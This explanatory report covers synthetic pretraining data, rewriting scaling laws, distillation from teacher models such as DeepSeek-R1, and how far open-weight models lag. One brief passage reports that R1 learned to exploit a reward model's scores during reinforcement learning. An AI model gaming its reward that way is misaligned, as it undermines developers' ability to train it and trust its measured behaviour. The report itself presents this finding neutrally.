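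Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which successive generations settle on a well-structured dataset instead of degrading. Both results come from highly simplified models, so large pretraining experiments are better evidence of what developers can expect.

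### Whether machine-written text can teach anything new

The information objection rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *W* be the facts about the world, *D* a set of natural documents, and *S* the text written by a model that learned only from *D*. Then

*I*(*W*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

where *I*(*A*; *B*) is the amount that *B* reveals about *A*, measured in bits. If a web page about a ferry leaves out the Sunday timetable, and no other page in *D* mentions it, no amount of rewriting will recover it.

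The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply that a model cannot benefit from text generated by a model trained on the same data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* that people commonly draw this conclusion.

For one thing, developers often bring in information from outside. A rewriter that trained on other documents may add some of what it learned from them. A test or a grade adds information too. If an attempt passes a check with probability *p*, the result supplies on average

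−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A pass/fail check gives an average of one bit of information per attempt when half the attempts pass, 0.47 bits when a tenth pass, and only 0.01 when one in a thousand does. This is tiny compared with the thousands of tokens in an attempt, but it identifies which answers to trust. A model can therefore improve through rejection sampling on its own answers, provided the check is reliable.

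The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to work out what follows from known information. By its measure, a proof adds no information to its axioms. Similarly, the rules of Go already determine the best moves, yet AlphaGo Zero had to play millions of games to find good ones. Search uses computation to work out what follows from known rules and turn it into examples that a model can learn from.

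In 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in data. Kim and colleagues draw on one of its lessons, about problems that are easier in one direction than the other. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than finding the two factors of 8,051. A program can generate many such examples by multiplying, and a model can then practise factoring the results. The program needs no new facts about arithmetic to make these examples, but solving them requires factoring, which the program never did.

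Finally, the theorem limits how much information a dataset contains, but a model may learn only a fraction of that. Yu and Xiong gave models a tenth of the natural text that a standard rule recommends for their size. Adding faithful rewrites made that text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repeating it did. Their two larger models, with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, beat models trained on fresh natural text instead. Outside knowledge may explain part of the gain, because the rewriters started from a model that had trained on much more text. The faithfulness reward discouraged them from adding such knowledge but couldn't rule it out.

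There is also evidence that a model can improve without a stronger model rewriting its training data. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, got better at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study by researchers mostly at Meta, compares data mixtures by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of data. With plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds natural ones reached a given level of performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training only on natural ones.

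Textbook passages that a model wrote from scratch were riskier. Models trained only on these did notably worse than those trained on web pages. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbook passages overtook those trained on natural text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on a mixture with two thirds never did. The researchers consider the textbook results largely consistent with theories of collapse, and the results for rephrased pages inconsistent with them. The results probably differ because each rephrased page starts from a different natural document, whereas only keywords and outlines from the web kept the textbook passages varied.

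The best share of rephrased text in the training data was around 30%. For pages rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in the smaller runs towards 30% in the larger ones. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model and was sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues, however, got good results from an even smaller rewriter.

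Natural web text matched the word frequencies of the tests best but didn't produce the best models, so closer resemblance to the test material doesn't fully explain the mixtures' advantage. Some of that advantage may have come from cleaning up bad pages, because the natural text in these experiments was unfiltered. A developer who starts with better pages might gain less.

### A law for predicting the effect of rewrites

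Roberts and colleagues developed a formula to predict how well a model will do with any share of rewrites. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a test text using the model's predictions. A lower figure means better predictions. The formula is

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*(*R*) + *F*(*R*, *D*, *T*)

where *N*, *D* and *R* are, as before, the new model's parameters, its training tokens and the share of those tokens that are rewrites. *T* is the number of different natural tokens available. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

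The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from training on too few tokens. Both shrink as the run gets bigger. The third, *E*(*R*), is the floor that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data:

*E*(*R*) = *E*₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)*R*) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)*R*)

This divides the test material into a part that natural text covers better and a part that rewrites cover better, with sizes λₙ and λₛ. ρₙ measures how common the first part is in rewrites compared with natural text, and ρₛ measures how common the second part is in natural text compared with rewrites. As *R* rises, the λₙ term grows because rewrites displace natural text, while the λₛ term shrinks because rewrites supply more of the second part. The floor is lowest where the two effects balance.

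The last term is a penalty for repeating natural text:

*F* = *P*(1 − *R*)^*s* × ((1 − *R*)*D*/*T* − 1)

The penalty applies only once the model starts repeating the natural text. Suppose a developer has 5 billion natural tokens and wants to train on 20 billion. Without rewrites, the model goes through the text four times, and the penalty for a model with 3 billion parameters (*P* = 0.0174 and *s* = 2.08) is 0.052. If half of the 20 billion tokens are rewrites, the model goes through the natural text only twice, and the penalty falls to 0.004.

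### Rewrites when natural text is plentiful

To fit the formula, Roberts and colleagues first trained models with enough natural text that it never ran out. They trained models of various sizes on eleven mixtures, from all natural text to all rewrites, at each of five compute budgets from 3×10¹⁸ to 9×10¹⁹ FLOP. They also trained models on natural text alone at two higher budgets, up to 3×10²⁰ FLOP. The natural text came from a collection of educational web pages, and the rewrites came from FinePhrase.

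They then used the formula to plan a run of 10²² FLOP, 33 times larger than any in the original set. The plan was for a model with 22 billion parameters, 76 billion training tokens and 32% rewrites. The result was 1.1% better than predicted. They also trained three models of the same size on other mixtures. The table compares the measured results with the values calculated from their final constants. They fitted those constants using the 32% run, but not the other three.

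| Share of rewrites | Too few parameters | Too few tokens | Floor | Predicted total | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.806 | 1.066 | 1.061 |
| 32% | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| 50% | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.725 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| 100% | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.790 | 1.051 | 1.052 |

The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest because generating text takes a smaller fraction of a larger budget, not because larger models learned more from rewrites. In the formula, the floor is lowest at about 33% rewrites for any budget.

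The best share of rewrites also depends on the test. It reached 100% for mathematics and code, while for question answering the formula gives 77% with unlimited computation. The educational pages contained little mathematics or code, but the rewriter had trained on both. One of the 16 sources in the general test, a collection of code in 100 programming languages, accounts for about a third of the average improvement over natural text alone. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only from 61.9% without rewrites to 62.2% with 32% rewrites.

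Rewrites add less when the natural text is better. When the researchers switched to DCLM, a stronger web dataset, the best share of rewrites fell to about 8%, and the estimated improvement in the floor fell from 0.083 to 0.006 bits per byte. The figure of roughly 30%, which also appeared in the Meta experiments, is therefore not a general rule.

### Beating the rewriter

The 22-billion-parameter model used about a tenth of its rewriter's training computation but predicted text better on 10 of the 16 sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. It did worse on code and some social media, and its overall average was slightly worse, at 0.983 bits per byte compared with 0.972.

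A model can therefore exceed its source on some kinds of text, but this comparison overstates how much the rewrites helped. The new model has about 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter. The equally large model that trained only on natural text also beat the rewriter on 6 of the 16 sources, so the rewrites account for only 4 of the 10 wins. The rewriter had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions, which made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The new model beat the version of the rewriter from before fine-tuning on only 3 sources, and its average was 0.983, compared with 0.943 for that version.

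Still, if the new model could not exceed the rewriter, it would not have had even those four extra wins. It could combine the rewriter's knowledge of code and other subjects with what it learned directly from natural pages.

### Rewrites when natural text runs out

The second setting comes closer to testing the information objection, because the rewriter starts with no more natural text than the new model. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion natural tokens and worked with four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size:

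1. They trained a rewriter of that size by going through the natural text once.
2. They taught it to follow rewriting prompts, using 4,000 examples from GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model.
3. It rewrote the natural text many times in the four FinePhrase formats.
4. They trained new models of the same size on different mixtures of the natural text and the rewrites.

At every model size, the best mixture of natural text and rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone in the general test. The advantage was clearest in long runs, because models overfitted when they saw the same natural text too often. At the largest budget, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.512 bits per byte (lower is better) after 24 passes through the natural text, and 1.241 at its best point during that run. With a mixture containing 71% rewrites, it scored about 1.165.

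The rewrites contained invented details and arithmetic mistakes, and one contradicted the biology page it came from, but training on them still helped the models overall. On question answering, however, the smallest model did best with natural text alone at every training budget but one, and rewrites helped the largest only after a long training run.

GLM-5.2's examples totalled only 7 million tokens, so they probably passed on little outside knowledge, although they did teach the rewriters a useful skill. Using a larger rewriter didn't help much. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on rewrites from the 3-billion-parameter rewriter closed at most 22% of the gap between models of those two sizes, even with the best mixtures. This suggests that most of the benefit came from seeing the same material in new forms.

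### How far one page can stretch

Kim and colleagues tested how much a model can gain from many rewrites of the same page. They started with 200 million tokens of web text, used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite it, and trained a new model with 300 million parameters. With 32 rewrites of every page, the new model did as well as they would expect from 1.48 times as much natural text. They tested it on ordinary web pages, so the improvement wasn't due to the test resembling the rewrites.

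The gain was small for the amount of text generated. The pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708, and the researchers generated about 18 tokens for each natural one. Roughly 38 tokens of rewritten text gave the same benefit as one new natural token.

They got more from the same pages by making "megadocs", long documents that keep related text together. One version joined all the rewrites of a page and put the original at the end, which raised the gain from 1.48 to 1.64 times. This worked slightly better than putting the original first, and the researchers suspect the reason is that working out a detailed page from its less detailed rewrites is harder and so teaches the model more. Another version split the page into pieces and had the rewriter explain how each part leads to the next. This raised the gain to 1.80 times and needed only about 14 generated tokens to match one natural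 token.

The rewriter was much stronger than the model trained on its rewrites, so some of the gain may come from distillation. But a model five times larger benefited more from the same rewriter, which would be surprising if the rewrites mainly helped a weak model catch up with a strong one.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are more pessimistic. They propose that a natural dataset can yield only a limited amount of extra value, however often a developer rewrites it. If *r* is the number of rewritten tokens per natural token and *c* is the limit, the rewrites are worth

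*c*(1 − *e*^(−*r*/*c*))

times the original dataset. With a limit of 2, for example, one rewrite of everything is worth 0.79 of the original dataset, and ten are worth 1.99. The limit falls as models get larger and as natural text becomes more plentiful. Qin and colleagues project that rewriting stops helping at about 7 billion parameters.

Roberts and colleagues point to their 22-billion-parameter model, which improved from 1.061 to 0.983 with rewrites, as evidence against this. The projection came from models with at most 600 million parameters, so it was a long extrapolation. The two groups also ran different tests. Qin and colleagues measured predictions on more text from the dataset they had trained on, so rewrites had no missing subjects to fill in. Roberts and colleagues had at most about nine natural tokens per parameter in the experiments where their natural text ran out. Qin and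 colleagues likewise found that rewriting performs best relative to repetition when natural text is scarce. Rewriting may therefore help mainly when developers are short of text, or when their text lacks something the rewriter can supply.

### Larger models, harder judgements and more generations

None of these experiments approaches the scale of frontier training. Arcee AI's open-weight model, Trinity Large, was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens as Roberts and colleagues' largest model. Its developers used trillions of rewritten tokens, but we can't tell from one finished model how well it would have done without them. If the limit on rewriting does fall as models grow, the largest developers may gain less from rewriting than small ones.

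The tests also had known answers. Researchers measured how well models predicted existing text or whether they answered multiple-choice questions correctly. Nobody can grade a political strategy or a novel in the same way. A developer can ask a model to pick the best of several drafts, but this adds useful information only if the judge can spot faults that the writer missed. Faults that both miss will pass into the next model.

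The evidence on repeated generations is even thinner. The Meta researchers and Roberts and colleagues each tested a single round of training on synthetic data. Yu and Xiong generated three batches, but always from the same natural documents, so errors couldn't build up across batches. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested longer chains, but with very small models and no quality checks. AlphaGo Zero improved over more than a thousand rounds, but the rules of Go allowed it to score every game without error.

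Natural text is also getting harder to identify. Roberts and colleagues dropped every web page collected in 2023 or later to limit machine-written text in their natural data, but a developer who wants a model to know about recent events can't do that.

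## How much of a leading model's ability passes through its outputs

A model trained on a leading model's answers can come close to the leading model's score on a narrow test, often with little data. It gains less of the leading model's broader ability, especially if it is small. Researchers disagree about how much the answers matter in a finished model, because developers now follow this training with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

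### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known measurements date from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models of several sizes, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 examples that R1 generated. The table shows the results on AIME 2024 (a hard mathematics competition for American school students), MATH (mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions).

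| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
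| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest student scored within 14 points of its teacher on MATH but 51 points below it on AIME. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest student scored 9 points above that, compared with 37 for the largest Qwen student and 46.5 for R1. The smallest student scored well above GPT-4o in mathematics but well below it in science, which suggests that a small model can learn a narrow skill without having a large model's knowledge.

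The 32-billion-parameter student's result is less surprising because the student does nearly as much computation per token as its teacher, R1, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. What a student learned in pretraining also matters. The largest Llama student has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Qwen student, but did slightly worse on AIME.

Small students can make up for some of their weakness with extra inference. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 55.5% to 83.3%, the same as the 32-billion-parameter student's score with this method. The smallest student reached 52.7% this way. The method works for problems with a single short answer, but there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among essays.

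Small students have since improved. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on answers from a later version of R1, scored 86% on AIME 2024. The far larger Qwen3-235B scored 85.7%. The newer student had a better teacher and a better starting model than earlier ones, so we can't tell which contributed more to the improvement.

### Narrow skills and broad ones

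Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, tested more directly how a student's size and training data affect what it learns. They had Qwen3-235B answer the same prompts twice, once with long reasoning and once without, and trained students of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. One collection had 1.3 million general prompts, and another had 300,000 mathematics prompts. The table shows how the students trained on the reasoning scored on questions that require a written answer.

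| Student | Mathematics, after general data | Other tasks, after general data | Mathematics, after mathematics data | Other tasks, after mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 22.4 | 41.3 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.7 | 60.5 | 39.7 | 38.3 |
| 3 billion | 55.4 | 64.7 | 57.5 | 48.6 |
| 7 billion | 66.3 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 60.4 |
| 14 billion | 74.7 | 74.2 | 81.3 | 69.2 |
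| Teacher | 92.1 | 84.4 | 92.1 | 84.4 |

Students with at least 3 billion parameters did better at mathematics when trained on the specialised data than on the general data, with less than a quarter as many examples. But every student did worse on other tasks with the specialised data than with the general data, and the gap was largest for the smallest students. The reasoning seems to be the cause, because the smallest student scored 31.8 on other tasks when trained on the same mathematics prompts with short answers.

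Training on long reasoning also takes more computation, because the reasoning has 5 to 20 times as many tokens as a plain answer. With the same amount of fine-tuning computation, Boizard and colleagues usually got better results by training a larger student on short answers. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Including it in only 25 to 50% of the examples gave most of the benefit. These comparisons leave out the computation used for pretraining, so they apply better to a developer that can download a larger model for free than to one that has to build it.

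A skill can also fail to carry over to a different kind of task. R1's 7-billion-parameter student, which solved more than half of the AIME problems, scored at most 2.5% on each of the tests of AI agents in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026). R1 could not use tools such as search engines when DeepSeek released it, so a student could hardly have learned to use them from its answers.

A student model can learn agent skills from suitable examples. In *CoT-Proxy* (2026), Qwen3-32B trained on an open-weight teacher's recorded attempts at fixing software. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, rose from 5.8% to 21.7%. When the researchers switched off the student's reasoning, the rate dropped to 5.1%. The student had learned to fix more faults by reasoning at length, so anyone who wants the benefit has to pay to run that reasoning on every task.

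### How much computation distillation saves

Anson Ho of Epoch AI bases the guess of a several-fold saving in computation, and a far larger one for a single skill, on a few comparisons. The first uses Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. These models needed several times less pretraining computation than usual for their GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores. Ho finds such a large difference suspicious because it means the estimate depends heavily on the choice of test.

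Ho therefore looked for models that keep about 95% of the original model's performance across many subjects. Olmo 3 trained on a sixth as many tokens as the best open models of its size and beat them on several tests. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

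Training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens takes a sixth of the computation, and training a model with a fifth of the parameters on the same amount of text takes a fifth. But Olmo's saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because distillation was only one part of its recipe. Speed is a rough guide to a model's size, and the mini models do worse on some tests, especially those that require recalling many facts. Ho calls the evidence "shoddy", says it only weakly suggests a several-fold saving, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

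Ho incorrectly says that the models distilled from R1 had access to its token probabilities. DeepSeek used ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 had written. This makes the result more relevant to developers that can buy only text, although R1's text included its full reasoning, which closed models no longer return.

Much larger estimates usually leave something out. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* reports that Qwen3-235B took nearly 60,000 times as much training computation as the 8-billion-parameter student that matched it on AIME. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion parameters per token, 2.75 times as many as the student, so that ratio would require it to have trained on about 22,000 times as many tokens. The figure evidently counts the student's fine-tuning but not its pretraining. If the two models trained on equal amounts of text, the real ratio is closer to three.

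The fine-tuning itself is certainly cheap. Ho puts DeepSeek's 800,000 examples at about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. That is roughly 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the pretraining of R1's own base model. At the usual six FLOP per parameter for each token, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is about a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training R1.

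Even 4 billion tokens may be more than a student needs to start reasoning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a model trained on just 920 of a reasoning model's answers to old AIME problems. It beat models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, on tens of thousands of problems. So few examples cannot contain much mathematics that the base model hadn't already seen. The student also wrote much longer answers than those models did, so the examples may mainly have taught it to use what it had already learned.

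### Starting a skill and improving it

Nathan Lambert and others draw a different conclusion from such results. They reason that if a few examples are enough to start a skill, developers can find them in many places, and most of the work comes afterwards. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says a teacher's answers can "seed" reasoning early in post-training. The developer then generates and filters more data, often from its own model, and improves the model through extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, when fine-tuning supplied a larger share of the total gain.

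Reinforcement learning depends on the student's own attempts because the algorithm changes the probabilities of things the student already does. For each token in an attempt, common versions of the method compute the ratio

*r* = (the current model's probability for the token) / (the probability under the model that wrote it)

When an attempt succeeds, training pushes the student towards each of its tokens in proportion to *r*, up to a limit. If the student wrote the attempt a few updates ago, its probabilities have barely moved and *r* is close to 1. If another model wrote the attempt and gave a token a probability of 50%, while the student gives it 0.1%, *r* is 0.002, and the student learns about a five-hundredth as much from that token as it would if *r* were 1. Such tokens often reflect knowledge that the student lacks. With a closed model, the developer usually can't compute *r*, because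 the API doesn't supply the probabilities.

Developers are strict about this even with their own models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model of that name, describes discarding any attempt written by a version of the model more than eight versions behind the current one. A developer can still use ordinary distillation, fine-tuning a student on another model's successful attempts.

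### Two models that started without a teacher

If a teacher only starts the process, a good enough base model should not need one. DeepSeek tested this with R1-Zero, which started from the same pretrained model as R1 but went straight to reinforcement learning. At each of 10,400 steps, it attempted 32 problems 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and in the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's 79.8%.

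R1-Zero beat R1 on GPQA, 75.8% to 71.5%. But it mixed languages in its reasoning, was hard to read, and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with R1's 83.3%. To fix these problems, DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which R1-Zero had not needed to become good at mathematics, and later added more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

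The test did not fully rule out learning from other models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added them on purpose. They therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, so it could not have copied its reasoning from o1. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored far higher than 22.3%.

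Microsoft's model is a stronger test, and it shows that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without a teacher's answers. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion per token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on human-written text, tried to remove machine-written pages, did not distill other companies' models, and started reinforcement learning from a version that had seen no reasoning examples. After thousands of steps, the finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 75% for R1. It also solved 52.8% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding software test.

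But filtering may have missed some of the reasoning examples people have posted online. Models also did much of the work supporting the training. They extracted questions and answers from textbooks, judged some of the student's answers and generated 130,000 tasks that use software tools. An AI agent turned about 2.1 million proposed changes to public software projects into runnable environments, and 265,617 of these passed all further checks. Any of these models could have influenced the student by selecting its problems or grading its answers.

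The experiment also took a lot of computing power. Microsoft pretrained the model on 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the model made 128 attempts at each suitable problem. A developer with a tenth of the computing power might not be able to use the same method, even though it knows that the method works.

### What the teacher adds

The strongest evidence that a teacher matters comes from the same DeepSeek paper. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, then compared it with the student that had learned only from R1's answers.

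| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1's answers, no reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Imitation produced higher scores on all four tests and cost the student's developer far less. R1 had learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning on a larger model, and the student could learn from its answers without repeating the millions of attempts. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and found no meaningful improvement on AIME. Alibaba also uses larger models to train smaller ones within its Qwen3 family. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), most of the smaller models got their reasoning from the larger ones, through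 fine-tuning and on-policy distillation.

Microsoft AI's own training also shows how much ability a model's text can transfer. When a training run broke down or a better base model became available, the company fine-tuned a fresh copy on attempts saved from the earlier run. About a million attempts were enough for the new copy to match the model that had written them. Attempts with wrong answers worked about as well as those with correct ones, so much of what the copy learned must have been how to work through problems.

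An outsider would probably get less from the same number of answers than Microsoft's student model did, because that student was closely related to its teacher and had access to all of its reasoning. Microsoft also found that copies trained only on the final version's attempts improved less when reinforcement learning resumed, perhaps because those attempts were less varied. Customers of a closed model normally see only the version on sale, not earlier ones.

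### New subjects, graders and Thompson's claim

Lambert accepts that a teacher is especially useful when a student enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics test on which American companies are far ahead. Reinforcement learning has trouble getting started there because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds is about 1.3%. If a few examples from a teacher raise its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 99.9%. Microsoft, which used 128 attempts per problem, trained only on problems that its model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. A developer without a teacher can work up from easier problems through rejection sampling, but this takes more computation.

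When a model learns from a teacher and then through reinforcement learning, it is hard to say what share of its final ability came from the teacher. Suppose a model scores 0 after reinforcement learning alone, 20 after learning from a teacher and 80 after both. Reinforcement learning added 60 of the 80 points, but without the teacher it would have added none. On tasks where the model already has some success, the teacher might only save time.

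A stronger model can also grade the attempts that a student model makes itself, as reinforcement learning requires. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude for grading, among other purposes, in a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges. Lambert doubts that this had much effect, because graders are messy to use during reinforcement learning and the number of exchanges was small. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, so 150,000 grades would have covered fewer than 300 of its 10,400 steps.

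But a developer can save grades and use them to train its own grader. DeepSeek trained the model that scored R1's helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, which an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. That many comparisons from a stronger model could therefore affect a much longer training run. They would not make the grader reliable, though. Guo and colleagues found that R1 could learn to exploit a model's scores, so they used such scores as rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

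In July 2026, Ben Thompson made the broader claim in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that Chinese companies can use frontier models as teachers instead of building reinforcement learning environments from scratch. He argued that this advantage has grown as reinforcement learning has become more important. Lambert replied that distillation doesn't work that way and that nobody could afford to use a model like Anthropic's Fable as a teacher throughout reinforcement learning.

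Lambert is right that a teacher's answers cannot replace an environment in which the student makes its own attempts. On-policy distillation does use a teacher at this stage, but the teacher must supply token probabilities, so in practice it has to be an open-weight model or one of the developer's own. Thompson's claim is more defensible if it means that a strong model can help build environments, as Microsoft's agent did with public software projects. Imitation can also make some reinforcement learning unnecessary, as R1's 32-billion-parameter student shows.

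Thompson also points out that the American company Thinking Machines used Chinese models to get its own reinforcement learning started. A developer looking for a few good examples doesn't necessarily need a closed American model.

### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

*OpenThoughts* compared several teacher models while keeping the other settings the same. Students of QwQ-32B did better on average than students of R1, by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics, even though R1 was the stronger model on most measures. R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on a programming test, 8 on GPQA and 23 on JEEBench, a set of entrance-exam problems. Similarly, the Olmo team failed to improve its fine-tuned model with answers from Qwen3 32B.

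A teacher's correct answers may be hard for a student to imitate, even if the teacher scores well on tests, because the tests measure whether the final answer is right and the student has to learn from every step. This can happen when the teacher skips steps that the student needs or writes text to which the student assigns very low probability. A very capable teacher may also be of little use to a student that already solves the easy problems and cannot follow the solutions to the hard ones.

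A model can also be strong overall but weak at a particular task. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested possible teachers on tasks across six websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 3 Pro on four of them, including a map site where its success rate was 45.4%, compared with 78.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Giving the teacher less room to reason improved its success rate on all six sites. These figures measure the teachers' own performance, so they don't show which would have produced the better student. But an agent that fails more often supplies fewer good examples for the same money.

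Student models can even surpass their teachers. The same paper cites an experiment in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student, trained on carefully selected data, outperformed its 235-billion-parameter teacher. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to good distillation from internal versions of Opus.

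Lambert suspects that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. But open models cannot supply examples of something that only the newest closed model can do.

### The missing experiment

The DeepSeek paper provides part of the data a proper test would need. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after training on R1's answers alone. The paper does not report a score for training on R1's answers and then applying reinforcement learning, which is how developers normally work. Guo and colleagues expected the extra stage to help substantially but left that experiment to others.

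A researcher could settle much of the argument by training copies of one base model in four ways:

1. Reinforcement learning only.
2. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers, then reinforcement learning.
3. Fine-tuning on an open-weight teacher's answers, then reinforcement learning.
4. Fine-tuning on a leading closed model's answers, then reinforcement learning.

All four would use the same problems and checkers, and the same budget, including the cost of making or buying the answers. The researcher would measure the scores throughout reinforcement learning, because the result could change with its length. If the first copy eventually catches up with the fourth, the teacher saved computation but added no lasting ability. The saving is then

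(computation the first copy needs to reach a score) / (computation the fourth copy needs to reach it)

If the fourth model stays ahead no matter how long training lasts, its teacher supplied something the model could not find on its own. A gap between the third and fourth models would show how much access to the closed model helps a developer that can already download a good teacher.

The tests would have to include broad knowledge and long agent tasks as well as mathematics, plus at least one field in which the base model almost always fails. The researcher would also need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, since small models seem to depend more on teacher models. The base model should have seen as little machine-written reasoning as possible. Olmo 3 would be a reasonable starting point, because its training data is public and Ettinger and colleagues have already tried reinforcement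 learning directly on its base model.

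## What the record shows about who has caught up

In early December 2026, the most capable model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot was only about three months behind Anthropic and OpenAI, despite having much less money and computing power. American officials say that Chinese companies got this close mainly by training on American models' answers, which is called distillation, while many researchers credit the companies' own engineering. Part of the official account cannot be right, because it says some Chinese models were trained on American models that did not yet exist when the Chinese models came out. But newer figures from Anthropic also weaken a well-known argument that distillation hardly mattered for DeepSeek.

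### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka measures the time between the day a model's weights became public and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
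| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These figures slightly understate how far open models lag, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. Computing power alone evidently doesn't determine the ranking, since Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres and its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed Moonshot's by about three months.

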